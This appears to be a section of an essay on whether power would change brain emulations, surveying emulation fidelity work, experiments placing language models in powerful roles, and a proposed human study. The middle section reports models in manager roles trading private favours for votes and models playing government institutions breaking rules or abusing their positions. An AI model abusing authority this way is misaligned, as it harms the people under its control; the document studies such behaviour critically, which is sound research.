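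### Whether an emulation would respond as a person does

These predictions assume that an emulation's emotions work as a person's do. The largest review of the human research found that power affects behaviour mostly through emotion. Emotion depends partly on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust how groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that current brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. A copy that lacked some of those details might reason well about tax but respond to a promotion very differently from Ilse.

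Researchers are still far from emulating a human being. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, the largest brain map so far is of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Google and its partners published it in September 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a software copy of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, that Eon Systems demonstrated in March. The copy can make a simulated body walk and groom itself, but it can't form memories. Scientists at Stanford plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that this is feasible. The Allen Institute expects human brain emulation to take a few more decades.

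Anyone who builds an emulation will have to check that it resembles the original person. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose comparing the two on many tests, from the firing patterns of neurons to memory, planning and prosocial behaviour. No standard set of tests exists yet, and they consider a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient to establish the resemblance.

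Such tests check whether the emulation resembles the original person, not whether it is an improvement. Linssen and Koene say that the emulation of a person with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. By the same reasoning, if Ilse became bossy whenever she was in charge of people, a faithful emulation should too. To check this, researchers would have to put her in charge of something before the scan and then do the same with the emulation. They should test the emulation soon after the scan, because Linssen and Koene think that leaving a biological body could itself change someone's personality and goals.

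Speed and fidelity can also compete for the same hardware. A computer advances a simulated brain in small steps of time. If each step covers Δ*t* subjective seconds and the speed ratio is *s*, then

*steps per outside second* = *s* / Δ*t*

A company that can't afford more hardware could therefore double Ilse's speed by doubling the length of each step. But Linssen and Koene warn that overly long steps can artificially make neurons fire in sync. They also raise the possibility that cheap emulations will be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature. So if a very fast copy became reckless, the company should rerun her from the same saved state with shorter steps before concluding that power was the cause. If the recklessness disappeared, the longer steps would be the likely cause.

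### From minutes to centuries

The manager could be in charge for a subjective century, which would take about 36 outside days. Any effects found in short experiments might fade as she got used to her position, or they might build up. If each subjective week in charge lowered her opinion of her staff by a thousandth of a standard deviation, no laboratory could detect the weekly change, but a century at that rate would lower her opinion by more than five standard deviations.

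Lasting change requires plasticity, the ability of connections between neurons to change with experience. Eon's fly lacks it. An emulation without plasticity couldn't slowly become corrupt, but she couldn't learn her job either. If an emulation's plasticity were slightly inaccurate, errors might accumulate over decades. Linssen and Koene warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it, and a manager with that kind of damage might seem corrupt. The company could run another copy for the same subjective century in a job with no subordinates. If that copy deteriorated as much as the manager, power probably wasn't responsible.

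The reset worker never lives more than 2.7 subjective years beyond her saved state, so human studies cover a much larger share of her working life. Spurs have even less time to change. Hanson expects them to do most of the work in his imagined economy, often in tasks that take about one subjective hour, or 3.6 outside seconds at Ilse's speed. The human evidence is least informative about long-serving managers, who could do the most harm to other people.

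### Language models in powerful roles

Researchers can't yet put emulated people in these positions, but they have put language models in them, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of human text. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), for example, describes an experiment that tested whether antisocial behaviour would emerge when one model played a prison guard and another played a prisoner.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models unequal roles, such as school principal and teacher, and had them talk for up to 15 turns. All six were more persuasive in the higher role, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Models in the lower role also complied with slightly more unsafe requests. In four of the six, the higher-ranking speaker said "we" more and "I" less, as human leaders tend to. These results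 show that models can write in the voice of a role and respond to another speaker's rank, but not that having power makes a model bolder.

Other experiments come closer to testing how models use power. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that models with complete control over how to split some money often preferred to split it fairly, although the wording of their instructions strongly affected their choices.

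Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five models play a game in which each received 20 tokens a round and could put some into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a model got back only 0.32 of each token it contributed. One model in each group was the manager, who could pay to punish or reward the others. When an elected manager also drew a salary, three models that had never traded private favours for votes began to do so, and two others did it more. This may have been obedience rather than corruption, because the experimenters had told every model to maximise its own earnings and a salary makes the post worth more. Each condition had at most five trials.

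In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had models play government institutions, such as a treasury or parliament, under three different divisions of authority. Another model judged whether they broke rules or abused their positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was judged to have done so at least once in 10 to 80 per cent of runs, depending on how authority was divided. They conclude that the division of authority matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. Their figures only partly support this, because under the division where Claude failed in 10 per cent of runs, the smallest Qwen model failed in 70 per cent. That gap is nearly as large as Claude's 70-point range across the three divisions.

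In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) separated assigned rank from ability. Two models independently rated how positive a film review was, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. Barkett counted a revision towards the partner's rating as deference. Some pairs were copies of one model, and others combined a stronger model with a weaker one. The instructions described the models as a senior expert and a junior trainee, as equals, or not at all. Each condition had about 500 trials.

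| Pair | Assigned rank | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical models | First is senior | 24% | 59% |
| Identical models | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| First is stronger | First is senior | 37% | 78% |
| First is stronger | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| First is stronger | First is junior | 77% | 74% |
| First is stronger | None | 76% | 75% |

Barkett concludes that differences in ability dominate rank, because the weaker model deferred about as often whatever its rank. But without a difference in rank, the stronger model deferred just as often as the weaker one. It stood its ground when it also had a senior title. Unequal pairs may have deferred more simply because they disagreed more often. Two copies of one model will often give the same rating, so neither has anything to defer to.

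These results seem to support the view that superiority has no effect without authority, but the instructions also specified whose judgement should take precedence, so a model that deferred was partly following them. In a pilot study that described only credentials and expertise, the gap in deference was 6 percentage points and not statistically significant.

### Why imitation is weak evidence

A language model has probably read about the experiments that researchers run on it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which about a third of people agreed with a group that was obviously wrong. One model never went along with the group when the instructions didn't mention the experiment, but did so in 83 per cent of trials when they named it. Two other models almost never conformed in either case.

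Models sometimes match human results. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a project in which models reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects from earlier experiments. But a model can learn a published effect from the literature even if the effect is false. If a model acted as though remembering having power improved its golf putting, it would be reproducing a result that failed to replicate in people.

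Failures are also hard to interpret. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that success varied with the model and the wording of the instructions, but that giving a model background information about the expected effect did not significantly improve its simulations.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, while an emulation would remember the event or know that it didn't remember. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches what a person produces without reproducing the brain processes that produced it.

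A model trained on Ilse's diary could likewise describe how a promotion felt, drawing on what she and millions of others have written about power. Many people have written that power corrupts, so the model might play a corrupt manager convincingly. That would be evidence of what people expect of managers, but little evidence of how a promotion would affect Ilse's brain.

### The missing human experiment

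People are still the best available subjects. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that assigns superior ability independently of control over a partner, although most of the disagreement between the views depends on separating the two.

Researchers could teach every participant to solve an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, then pair each with a partner who had received either the same training or none. This would vary the participant's advantage without changing the participant's own skill. In each group, half the participants would also decide the size of their partner's bonus, while a computer would decide it for the rest. Everyone would know that the pairings and control over the bonus were assigned at random, so nobody could take either as a sign of merit.

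The researchers would measure participants' sense of power, the risks they take for real money and how they treat their partners. In this table, "change" means that participants differ in risk taking or in how they treat their partners from participants who have an equal partner and no control.

| | Control over others is necessary | Feeling powerful is enough | Fast thinking feels powerful | Speed turns into control |
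|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partner, no control | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Less able partner, no control | No change | Change if superiority makes them feel powerful | No change | No change unless the partner comes to depend on them |
| Equal partner, control | Change | Change if they feel powerful | No change | Change |
| Less able partner, control | Same change as with an equal partner | Larger change if superiority adds to the feeling | No change | Same change as with an equal partner |

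Researchers should measure participants' sense of power separately. Under the strict view, participants with a less able partner could report feeling powerful, as long as they didn't act differently. If feeling powerful is what matters, participants whose sense of power rises should act differently whether or not they have control. Researchers should also ask how fast participants' thoughts felt, because waiting for a slower partner could affect that.

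How participants treat their partners is the hardest thing to measure. Asking participants without control to divide money with their partner would give them control. Researchers could instead have people who don't know which group a participant is in rate how patient and polite the participant's messages are. At the end, every participant could also make one unexpected decision about their partner, such as how many dull forms the partner has to fill in. Dividing the puzzle winnings would be a worse measure, because someone might give a less able partner a smaller share for having solved fewer puzzles.

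The experiment would need about 800 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either ability or control. It would need about 3,200 to have the same chance of detecting a 0.2 standard deviation difference in the effect of control between people with equally able partners and people with less able ones.

A longer version could test whether superiority leads to control. Over several sessions, partners could spend their winnings on hints from participants. If superior participants changed only after their partners came to rely on the hints, control would be the likely cause. If they changed during the first session, before anyone had bought a hint, superiority itself would be the better explanation.
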